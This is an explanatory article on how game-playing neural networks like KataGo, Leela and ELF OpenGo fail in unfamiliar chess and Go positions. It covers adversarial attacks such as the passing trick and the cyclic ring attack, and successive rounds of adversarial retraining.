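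In game positions with extra pieces, the network's agreement with Stockfish was barely half as high as in ordinary ones. Some of this disagreement is probably harmless, since a player with an extra queen often has many winning moves and Stockfish's ranking of them matters little. Mészáros and colleagues argue that late positions have fewer good moves and are therefore easier to match, but by that reasoning agreement should have been higher here than in ordinary game positions. The test doesn't show how many of the network's moves gave up a win.

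In the shuffled starting positions, agreement with the top ten looks high only because there are few moves to choose from. Just the pawns and knights can move, which allows at most 20 legal moves, and both programs rarely push a pawn a single square. The first moves they chose are more informative. In Chess960, the network pushed the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares in 72 per cent of the positions, compared with 28 per cent for Stockfish, so it largely repeated the same two moves however the pieces were arranged. Given how often each program played each move, they would have agreed in about 12 per cent of positions even if the arrangement had no effect on the network's choice. They agreed in 23 per cent, so the arrangement did have some effect.

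With knights and rooks, the network's choices were close to random. By a rough count, a board with nine knights and three rooks allows about 70 legal moves, so a random legal move would be in Stockfish's top ten about one time in seven, the same rate as the network's. The network still followed the rules but no longer favored better moves to any useful degree, although with so much material even a poor move may still win.

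### Full games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues then held a separate tournament for each of three games. The network played 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish, set to levels 0 to 4 out of 20. In standard chess it scored 61 per cent and came third of six, just behind level 3. In Chess960 it scored 36 per cent and came fifth, between levels 1 and 0.

The Chess960 result may understate how much playing strength the network lost. To vary the games, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side before the contestants took over. By then many pieces would have left their unusual starting squares, so the network did not have to play the opening, when a Chess960 board looks least like ordinary chess.

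In the third game, Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces. White wins by checkmate, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Ordinary Stockfish can't play when one side has no king, so the opponents were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an offshoot that supports chess variants. The network came last with a score of 15 per cent, though about 96 per cent of its moves were legal.

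The network won 31 games as White and 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table and overall score show that 76 is the total for both colours.) Mészáros and colleagues say the better record as Black suggests that the network coped with a new objective. But Black also won about 61 per cent of the games between the Fairy-Stockfish versions, so the variant itself favours Black by enough to explain the difference. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess as well, so the network may have captured pieces as it would in ordinary chess, which happened to suit the new goal.

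The tournaments also gave the network ratings of +88 in standard chess and −110 in Chess960, but the 198-point difference doesn't measure how much weaker it was with shuffled pieces. The rating method sets the average of the six players in each tournament to zero, so each rating is only the network's distance from the average of its own field. If the network alone gets weaker, its opponents' ratings go up. If the opponents also get weaker, the average falls with them and the ratings don't reflect the shared decline. The tournaments do show that the network's strength relative to Stockfish fell by about two of Stockfish's levels when the pieces were shuffled.

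### Why Lichess ratings showed no drop

On Lichess, the same network had a rating of 1,550 in standard chess at the fastest time limit, 1,571 in Chess960 and 1,178 in Horde. The first two ratings suggest that shuffling the pieces did not weaken its play.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from the difference in opponents. Stockfish searches for the best move the same way in both games, whereas people rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings. Chess960 therefore weakens human players too, and a network that weakens along with them keeps its rating. This fits the finding by Ruoss and colleagues that their network's rating fell by 515 points against bots, most of which presumably search.

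The explanation is plausible but untested, and the ratings have other problems. In standard chess, 14 per cent of the network's opponents were people and the average opponent was rated 1,572. In Chess960, the figures were 57 per cent and 2,041. The network scored 30 per cent in Chess960, which would put its rating near 1,890 if every opponent had been rated 2,041. Its actual Chess960 rating of 1,571 is therefore rough, because either the opponents' strength varied a great deal or the rating had not settled after 100 games.

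The standard rating may also be too low. The network drew 41 per cent of those games, compared with 14 per cent in Chess960 and 5 per cent in the standard tournament. Mészáros and colleagues attribute the draws to repeated positions, which their network, like Ruoss's, can't detect. If it lost points by repeating moves in winning positions, the real difference between standard chess and Chess960 would be larger than the ratings show.

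The comparison with Stockfish is better evidence because the tournament fixed the opponents and the number of games. It supports the view that policies store past results insofar as a program that searches gains an advantage over a policy when the game becomes unfamiliar. It doesn't show how much search would have helped this particular network. The network was also fairly weak even in standard blitz, where it was rated 1,493, while Ruoss and colleagues' network of the same size reached 2,299 against bots. Stronger policies might keep a larger or smaller share of their strength in unfamiliar games.

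### A maze the network could not see

The maze experiment by Tamassia and Böhmer looks like a case of complete collapse. When they moved the gaps in the walls after training, standard AlphaZero kept searching in front of the closed gap. They did not test the policy alone, but its result follows from the network's only input, the player's coordinates, which did not show that the gaps had moved. If the policy always played its most probable move, it would follow the old route to the closed gap, push against the wall until time ran out, and score zero. The chess networks, by contrast, received the entire altered board as input, which gave them a chance to adapt.

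All the improvement over policy-only play therefore came from search, and the details of the search mattered more than its size. When only one gap had moved, AlphaZero in some cases did better if its search did not use the policy's priors, but it still did far worse than the modified search, which solved every maze. Standard AlphaZero also did best when c, the weight on exploration, was at or near zero, even though a changed environment might seem to call for more exploration. Extra exploration spreads the visits over many short paths, while a greedy search goes deep enough to reach the block on the path it ranks highest.

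Tamassia and Böhmer removed the parts of their modified search one at a time in the two mazes where both gaps had moved. Restoring a large exploration bonus hurt performance when the search was small, and discarding the search tree after each step hurt it more. Both changes mattered less with more visits, but the rule against revisiting squares remained essential.

### One or two extra stones in Go

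Go policies can fail after a much smaller change than shuffling the back rank in chess. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one stone, or one of each colour, to positions from recorded games, almost always inside territory that one player had already secured. KataGo, searching with 800 visits, evaluated the positions. The added stones could change its estimate of the chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points, and the original best move had to remain good. An attack on the policy succeeded if the policy's new first choice lowered the estimated chance of winning by at least 50 points.

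When Lan and colleagues added two stones, they found at least one such position in 92 per cent of games for KataGo's policy, and in 96 or 97 per cent for the policies of three weaker programs. Attacks on the value network succeeded even more often, where success meant that the network misjudged the altered position by at least 50 points.

These rates are the share of games in which an automated search found a failure. For KataGo's policy, the search ran the network about 128,000 times per game on average, so only a tiny share of the altered positions fooled it by this strict standard. Lan and colleagues also had no way to steer a program into these positions during a game, unlike the adversary behind the cyclic attack. The result shows that a policy can make serious mistakes in positions close to ordinary ones, but a few random extra stones would hardly ever cause one.

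Lan and colleagues also attacked KataGo with small amounts of search, using 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games with a successful attack, one stone | Games with a successful attack, two stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (policy only) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

KataGo was slightly easier to fool when it searched for a few visits than when it used its policy alone, perhaps because such a short search relies on the value network, which was the easier target. At 50 visits, search prevented many of the mistakes. Lan and colleagues call 50 visits superhuman, citing MuZero, but the estimates for KataGo put the threshold at 64 visits or more. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how often a clearly superhuman program would make such mistakes.

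The mistakes that remained with search were also less obvious. Three amateur players checked examples with the original best move as a hint. They recognized all of the policy's mistakes as losing moves, but only 70 per cent of those KataGo made with search.

Part of the weakness comes from the networks' input, which includes the recent moves as well as the board. An added stone that hardly affects the board can still change this input a lot, because it looks like a move that a player has just made. Lan and colleagues found that the policies rely too much on the last move, so they may respond to the stone even though it achieves nothing. In their tests, averaging KataGo's policy over two versions of the move order reduced the attack's success rate from 84 to 58 per cent with one added stone and from 100 to 89 per cent with two. This averaging gave better protection than 25 visits of search.

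### Ladders

Ladders test whether a Go program has learned a rule or a collection of cases. A ladder is a chase and is often the first tactic a beginner learns. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the defender has only one move that might save the threatened stones, and the attacker has only one that keeps up the threat. The same pattern recurs one space further along the diagonal. If the chase reaches the edge of the board or the attacker's own stones, the defender's stones are lost. If it reaches a friendly stone, they escape and the attacker is left badly overextended. One distant stone can decide the outcome, and a person can find that stone by following the diagonal.

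ELF OpenGo, which Facebook's researchers trained in the style of AlphaZero, never fully learned ladders. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested it on 100 ladder positions and report that it learned ladder moves slowly and still made mistakes at the end of training, after 20 million self-play games. Facebook AI (2019) suggests that the network probably learned ladders one length at a time, with extra training for each additional step, instead of learning a pattern that applies to any length. If so, a ladder longer than those in training is an unfamiliar position, even though every step of it looks ordinary. This explanation fits the limited range of the look-ahead found inside Leela.

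Search doesn't make up for this, even though nearly every move in a ladder is forced. Facebook AI's explanation is that the probability of picking every correct move in a long sequence is low, even if each one is likely. For example, if each move has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, the chance of getting 30 in a row right is about 21 per cent. This describes MCTS only loosely, because MCTS doesn't pick its moves at random. But a simulation that stops partway through the ladder returns only the value network's estimate of how the ladder will end.

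According to a passage from the paper quoted in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits generally improved the program's play in ladders, a tactic taught to novices, but did not eliminate its mistakes. In ordinary games, each doubling of the search still added about 200 Elo points, so the same increase made the program several hundred points stronger overall. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites ELF OpenGo's ladder mistakes as an example of the imperfections in programs trained this way.

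In some of ELF OpenGo's games against top professionals, its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly. Tian and colleagues attribute these drops to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals could not hold on to the advantage in any of these games.

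## How superhuman Go programs blunder into the cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained opponents to find KataGo's mistakes and discovered two ways to make it lose games it should have won easily. The passing trick beat KataGo's policy almost every time but stopped working once KataGo searched for 32 visits per move. The cyclic attack won most games even when KataGo used ten million visits.

### Capture, liberties and life

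Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones.

A group is alive, meaning permanently safe, if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group is dead if it can't make two eyes, connect to a living group or capture the stones around it. Dead stones often stay on the board, since neither player gains by using moves on them. If two groups without two eyes surround each other, they race to capture each other, and the one with fewer liberties usually loses.

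Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs need fixed rules instead. Under the rules Wang and colleagues used, a stone stays on the board unless it is certain to die even if the opponent never defends, and an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

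The adversaries started from random weights, because Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could query KataGo's network but not copy it. Such an adversary would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little, so it first played old, weak versions of KataGo without search. When it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. For the cyclic attack, Wang and colleagues then raised KataGo's search in steps, from 2 visits per move to 131,072. One pass through the adversary's smaller network took about a fiftieth of the computation of a pass through KataGo's.

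This training rewarded the adversaries only for beating KataGo, so they never had to learn to play Go well. *Human games*, a page of game records from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the authors worked, shows a novice beating both. The novice, Tony Wang, who is one of the authors, won by 36.5 and 65.5 points against the cyclic adversary and by more than 250 points against the passing adversary. On the Go server KGS, the cyclic adversary played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level. It planned its moves as if its opponents would play like KataGo's policy, which may have made it lose some games.

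Elo ratings are unreliable here because they only work if a player who usually beats a strong opponent also beats weaker ones. The cyclic adversary won 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The Elo formula would place it more than 600 points above a program already far stronger than any human.

### The passing trick

In the passing trick, the adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board and scatters a few stones there that a human player would consider dead. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with those stones still on the board. Most of KataGo's empty territory touches stones of both colours and counts for neither player, so the adversary's corner is enough to win.

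The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's policy alone, after training with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its value network always gave it more than a 99.5 per cent chance of winning. The network predicted a lead of about 135 points on average, but KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's small network predicted the results of these games almost perfectly, so the positions were not too hard for a network to judge.

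Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, since it works only under computer rules. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) replies that KataGo has no built-in knowledge of how humans play, so its safety under human rules was largely luck. KataGo had also trained under computer rules more often than under most others, and its network receives the rules as input. The difference in rules does help explain why nobody had noticed the problem, because people playing by human rules could not have won this way.

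The passing adversary, which had trained only against KataGo without search, won much less often when KataGo searched even a few visits. The adversary normally planned as if KataGo would play straight from its policy, and it won 15 per cent of games this way against KataGo at 8 visits. It won 88 per cent when it predicted each reply by running KataGo's 8-visit search itself, so much of the drop at 8 visits came from its inaccurate model of its opponent. At 16 visits, though, the adversary won only 8 per cent of games even with an accurate model.

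Search can correct this mistake quickly because the end of the game is only one or two plies away. Suppose KataGo's search tries a pass and the value network scores the position at +0.99. If the next visit to that branch tries a pass by the adversary, the game ends and the search uses the true result, −1. The average for passing falls to about zero, while the other moves still look close to +0.99. A very high prior on passing can still direct most of an 8-visit search to that move, which may be why the adversary with an accurate model did so well at 8 visits.

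Without search, one older KataGo network, the strongest of its size, lost every game even to a program that played random legal moves. It became much harder to beat with four visits of search, and it also stopped losing to random moves when Wang and colleagues prevented it from passing early. These results fit the view that a policy can fail badly outside its training and that a little search corrects the failure.

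### The cyclic attack in a game

Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code to block the passing trick, letting it pass only when it had no legal moves outside its own secure territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against this defended version, which was about as strong as the original in ordinary play. They then trained a new adversary against the defended version, and that adversary found the cyclic attack.

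In one typical game, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. Before move 10, its estimated chance of winning was above 90 per cent, and a human expert agreed that Black was well ahead. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group that looked dead in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded it with stones that linked up into a ring, or cyclic group. At move 74, the adversary began to surround the ring, which took more than a hundred moves.

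Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. According to the expert, even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the right move. KataGo played elsewhere, the adversary closed the last escape, and the ring was lost. The game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no chance to recover.

In most of the games it loses to the cyclic attack, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for almost the whole game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture. In some games it swings back and forth first. In one, it did so between moves 248 and 272, during a fight over repeated captures, while the adversary's estimate changed much more slowly.

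The attack depends on forming a ring, which requires a large enough board. The adversary and its victim both trained on smaller boards too, but the adversary formed rings and won games only on boards of at least 12×12.

### Win rates and their uncertainty

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the games below. The intervals for the two largest searches are calculated here from the number of games, using the same exact method as Wang and colleagues' graphs.

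| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (policy only) | Defended | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | Defended | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
| 4,096 | Original | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1,000,000 | Original | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | Original | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

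The baseline for the results at one and ten million visits is the 97.3 per cent win rate, since all three come from the original KataGo. If the adversary's true win rate at a million visits were still 97.3 per cent, it would lose nine or more games in fewer than one in 100,000 50-game matches, so more search did help KataGo.

The drop from 82 to 72 per cent is much less certain. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

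√(0.82 × 0.18 / 50 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 50) ≈ 0.084,

so a gap of 10 points is only about 1.2 standard errors, and chance could easily produce it. KataGo also ran 10 parallel searches at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million, to finish the games in a reasonable time. Splitting a fixed number of visits among more parallel searches tends to weaken play, so the larger search was probably not quite as strong as its visit count suggests. Even so, it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

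The adversary's win rate also understates how often KataGo blundered into the cyclic attack. The adversary lost nine games in a set of 50 at a million visits, but in five of those nine it had surrounded a ring and had a winning position before making a mistake. KataGo therefore reached a lost position in at least 46 of the 50 games. In all five cases, the adversary found the right move once its search modelled KataGo as searching too, although it sometimes had to simulate 100,000 of KataGo's visits.

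FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* lists sample games at ten million visits in which the adversary won by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost by 127.5 and 282.5. The margins are large because the adversary gives up most of the board to build the ring, so the result depends on whether the capture works.

### Longer searches and longer traps

When KataGo searches more, the adversary's win rate may fall for reasons other than KataGo judging rings better. The adversary then predicts KataGo's moves less accurately, and a longer search might happen to create fewer rings. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether more visits helped KataGo find the right move in positions from games it had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win that game.

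| KataGo's visits | Winning move found, 10 selected positions | Winning move found, 6 positions with the capture three moves away |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

Search corrected most of these mistakes, but a trap only three moves long could require 50,000 visits or more, and one of the six took between 1 million and 2.5 million. This counts against the idea that a network able to look ahead will find short lines in unfamiliar positions. Any look-ahead that KataGo's network has learned was not enough here, even when combined with 1,600 visits of search.

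The final adversary set longer traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 of the earlier version's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits in each, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

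The adversary had to learn to set such traps. After 220 million training steps, it reliably beat KataGo's policy with an earlier attack on large groups short of liberties, but it won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. By 270 million steps it had mostly switched to rings, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps, when its traps became longer. Search thus protected well against attacks developed without search in mind, but much less against an adversary trained against it.

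The passing adversary never trained against a KataGo that searches, which complicates its comparison with the cyclic attack. More training might have improved its results at 16 or 32 visits, but could have done little to hide a mistake that the rules expose within two plies. In the cyclic attack, the ring stays on the board for a hundred moves or more, and the same error affects nearly every position the search evaluates before the capture.

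Playing strength did not reliably protect against the attack either. While the adversary still used its earlier attack on large groups, it improved against KataGo's later policies but began to win less often against a very early one. That early network probably did not detect the trap. When far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the large group.

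### Human players and other Go programs

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the study and a strong amateur player, learned the attack himself by studying the adversary's games. He built a small group for the program to surround, then surrounded the program's ring of stones and made its capture certain before the program defended it. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win him the game.

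With no computer help during play, Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero, an open-source Go program in the style of AlphaGo Zero, at 100,000 visits each. FAR AI reports that he also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest program then available there, which ran its own version of KataGo. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

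Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 head starts of three, five and nine stones, playing one game at each, and won all three. A top human professional with nine extra stones would be almost certain to beat any opponent, so even one such win would be extraordinary without the attack. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could reproduce.

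The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on. It won 8 of 132 games, or 6.1 per cent, against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142, or 3.5 per cent, against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. The 95 per cent intervals are roughly 3 to 12 and 1 to 8 per cent, so the difference between the two programs could be due to chance.

These low rates don't show that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo judge rings better than KataGo does. The adversary planned as if it were playing KataGo, so it often mispredicted their moves. In an online discussion of the attack, Wu reported testing Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another program of the same type, and finding that all three badly misjudged the rings in his test positions. He thought an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would probably beat it consistently. Pelrine's results against Leela Zero support this, since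 a person can adjust to an opponent's actual moves.

### An attack on AlphaZero

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, independently developed a similar method at DeepMind. They wanted to measure a program's exploitability, meaning how much the best possible opponent could gain against it. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a perfect player would average zero over both colours in a game without draws. Nobody can compute the best opponent in Go, but an adversary that wins a share w of its games shows that exploitability is at least

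w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−1) = 2w − 1.

For the cyclic attack, this gives 0.946 out of a maximum of 1 at 4,096 visits, and 0.44 at ten million visits. The second figure is less certain, with an interval from about 0.15 to 0.68.

Timbers and colleagues used the same kind of search to train an adversary against a replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the adversary won 90 per cent of games when the replica did not search and 65 per cent when it searched with 800 visits. By the formula above, the replica's exploitability was at least 0.80 without search and 0.30 with it.

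This makes it less likely that only KataGo has such weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence about superhuman programs, because at 800 visits the replica may have been weaker than the best humans.

### Are these programs superhuman?

After Pelrine's wins, some people claimed that there are probably no superhuman Go programs. This claim is hard to defend if "superhuman" means better than humans who simply try to play well, because ELF OpenGo had a perfect record against top professionals and later KataGo networks are stronger. But Pelrine's results directly support the claim if "superhuman" means that no human can reliably beat the program.

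Gleave and colleagues argue that worst-case performance has fallen behind average performance. By their account, KataGo is superhuman on average but not in the worst case. This describes the results well, but the average depends on the opponents and positions a program usually meets, and these can change quickly once a winning trick becomes public.

One participant in the same discussion as Wu objected that a KataGo-style program, rather than the humans, had found the strategy. The program used 7 to 14 per cent of the computation that went into KataGo. The participant argued that if someone found a way to beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen by querying a simulation of him millions of times, it would be unclear who had really won. Another participant replied that anyone preparing to play Carlsen would study his games with a computer and gladly use any refutation it found.

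The objection matters more for who deserves credit than for how strong KataGo is. A player who had learned the attack used it without a computer against programs other than the one the adversary had trained on. A fairer complaint is that humans never face this test in the same form. Carlsen would notice if he kept losing in one opening and would stop playing it, but KataGo's network is frozen, so it has the same weakness in the hundredth game as in the first.

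The participant who raised the objection also doubted that the attack worked on other programs, because the adversary had done poorly against Leela Zero. One of the authors replied that even the 3.5 per cent win rate against ELF OpenGo is far too high for such a weak player. Someone who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top-ranked human would be rated about 3,250, among the best 250 players in the world. The participant withdrew the point about other programs, but still objected to describing the result as though Go had once been "solved", which would require knowing the best play from the starting position.

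## Why the cyclic blunder survives retraining

KataGo's training has included cyclic positions since December 2022, and its later networks hardly ever lose to the original adversary. But for each retrained network, researchers trained a new adversary that beat it, usually with a variation on the same attack.

The blunder may survive retraining because self-play games contain too few large rings of stones for a network to learn from. Another possibility is that the convolutional design shared by KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo makes rings hard to evaluate. Or a program that only plays itself may keep mistakes that its opponent never punishes. These explanations overlap, because self-play also determines which positions are missing from the data.

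### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed that network design and missing data together explain the blunder. In each layer of a convolutional network, every point on the board receives information only from the points around it. Information about a distant stone therefore has to move one point at a time through dozens of layers, and the network has to learn each step separately during training.

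Suppose the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones. In Wu's example, a stone has one liberty of its own to the north and receives a total of three from the east, so it passes four to the west. It also receives one from the west, so it passes two to the east. Adding the stone's own liberty to the two totals it receives gives the group's correct count, 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. This method works for any group without a loop, even one with branches, because no total returns to the stone it came from.

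Because a ring has no ends, liberty totals passed from stone to stone can go round it and count the same liberties again. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has four liberties, each next to a single stone. After 20 steps, the totals reaching a stone from each direction have gone all the way round and are both four, so the count at that stone is at least eight. After 40 steps it is at least 16. A ring close to capture would therefore seem to have liberties to spare, which is the kind of mistake KataGo makes.

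To count liberties correctly, the network would have to keep track of which ones it had already included. Wu compares the shortcut to a common programming bug, in which code follows connections without marking the places it has visited, so it works on branching structures but fails on loops. The correct method uses more of the network's capacity, and ordinary self-play hardly rewards it. A few layers are enough to recognize small rings, such as the stones around one eye, which are very common. Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, so the shortcut adds almost nothing to the average training loss.

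He said he was more than 70 per cent confident in the fairly broad claim that, even if he had the details wrong, convolutions and scarce data were the main reason for the blunder.

### Edited positions and activations

One reader doubted that this could be the full explanation, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring. He had compared positions in which one group surrounds another, and KataGo consistently misjudged them only when the surrounding group connected back to itself. This held whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or between the ring and the group inside.

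In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on a Go forum, RobertJasiek asked how Wu could know what the network had learned without reverse-engineering it. "Definitely it's not proven!" Wu answered, but he had some indirect evidence. The network predicts who will own each point, so he could edit a position and see which groups it predicted would survive. The large error appeared when he added the connection that closed the ring, but not when he made other changes nearby. Years earlier, he had also trained networks with too few layers for information to cross the board. In those networks, the benefit of having two eyes spread only part of the way along a group, and the most distant stones were no longer rated as definitely alive. This shows that information travels along a group in steps, but not that the network adds up liberties along the way.

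Wang and colleagues made similar edits, recolouring one or two stones or moving a stone by one point. The edits broke the ring but left the score, the best move and the fate of every group essentially unchanged. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the original and edited positions very differently.

Wang and colleagues then compared the network's activations, layer by layer, on the original board and the edited one with the broken ring. The activations were still fairly similar in layer 25, out of about 40, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. The researchers also ran a later KataGo network, which had trained on cyclic positions, on the board with the ring. The same channels changed in much the same way as when the ring was broken, so they are probably involved in the mistake. Such a late difference fits a calculation that takes many steps, but it doesn't show what the channels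 represent, and they could respond to rings without counting liberties.

A game described by Wang and colleagues fits the hypothesis less well. KataGo misjudged a ring that was still missing one stone. If the network counted strictly along connected stones, it would treat this ring as an open chain and judge it correctly. The hypothesis could still explain the error if the network already counts stones as connected when the opponent can't easily separate them.

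### Retraining KataGo on cyclic positions

Adversarial training adds examples of an attack to a program's training. From December 2022, KataGo began 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack already under way, and played both sides from there. Wu later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent.

Within two months, Wu saw many of the network's predictions change dramatically, which supports his claim that such positions had been too rare. In RobertJasiek's thread, he reported that most of the improvement was in positions close to the final capture. He expected earlier positions to take longer, because the network has to learn how the capture turns out before it can learn what leads to it. Until then, an attacker could still win by making the capture inevitable many moves in advance.

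By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against a new KataGo network with just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned an adversary that won 65 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from this attack to the training data, and the adversary's win rate fell to 3 per cent against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

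Renewing the attack did not take steadily more computation. Fine-tuning the adversary with the larger ring took 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor), compared with about 1,100 for each of the two adversaries before it. Tseng and colleagues guess that the one immediately before it took longer because it trained against a long series of opponents and happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack.

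Pelrine copied both newer cyclic attacks against the December 2023 network without computer help during play. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, he needed more than 20 attempts to win with the earlier attack at 512 visits. With the later one, which uses a larger ring, he won on his third attempt at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two, after which KataGo would normally capture one back. But the adversary has set up the game so that recapturing would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid, so a group that should have died gets its second eye and lives. KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids, and giving up the two stones would gain KataGo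 nothing even without the rule.

The gift attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply beyond about 1,000. Pelrine copied it successfully when KataGo played without search, but failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack scales badly because the trap has a short, fixed length. The attack works only if KataGo searches enough to prefer the gift to other moves but not enough to find what follows. In the cyclic attack, however, the adversary can lengthen the trap by giving the stones around the ring more liberties, so that KataGo has to find its defence earlier.

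After Wu added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training, the same adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The gift attack doesn't need a ring, so miscounting liberties around rings can't explain all of KataGo's blind spots.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If rings were just too rare in training, training on more of them should teach a network to evaluate them correctly. Tseng and colleagues tested this by starting from the 2022 KataGo network and alternating between defence and attack for nine rounds. In each round, they first trained the network on games played 18 per cent against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then fine-tuned the adversary against the improved network. The nine rounds took 282 GPU-days for defence and 5,114 for attack. The final network was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original in ordinary play,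 though still clearly superhuman.

At 256 visits, each new network quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it trained on. But all nine adversaries used rings, and each found a new variation that worked, changing the size and location of the ring and especially the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, who can capture the inside group before losing the ring. The ninth adversary, which no network had trained against, won 59 per cent of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

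Rarity therefore can't be the full explanation. The network trained on many rings and learned to handle particular shapes, much as ELF OpenGo seems to have learned ladders one length at a time. Nine adversaries may still have provided too little variety. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, since defending against any one known attack takes little compute.

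With at least 16 visits, the later networks usually still beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because their training data kept the games from every previous round. The adversaries had to find new variations. A participant in the discussion with Wu had instead predicted that a network unable to represent rings in general might learn to treat them as dangerous in one corner, lose to them in another, and forget the first case while learning the second.

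Tseng and colleagues also tested the final network against two adversaries from outside the nine rounds. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet settled on the cyclic attack. It still developed a cyclic attack, which leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture. It won 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The other adversary, which passes on its first few moves, won 91 and 5 per cent at the same settings. Neither won simply by searching more than the defender. When the defender used 512 visits, these two adversaries and the gift adversary won between 13 and 29 per cent of games without any search.

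The ninth adversary also won 36 per cent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network. The two kinds of adversarial training evidently left some of the same weaknesses.

### A Go program without convolutions

A transformer can combine information from any two parts of the board in one layer, so it does not have to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour. Wu had said he had no idea whether a transformer would judge rings better. Tseng and colleagues trained one with 16 layers, using only games it played against itself, so it could not have learned the mistake from a convolutional program's games.

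The transformer made the same mistake. With 512 visits, it lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. With 65,536 visits, when it plays at about the level of the best humans, it lost 78 per cent to a fine-tuned adversary. Pelrine beat it at that setting too. According to *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, he gave the groups around the ring plenty of liberties so that the program would have to notice the danger early.

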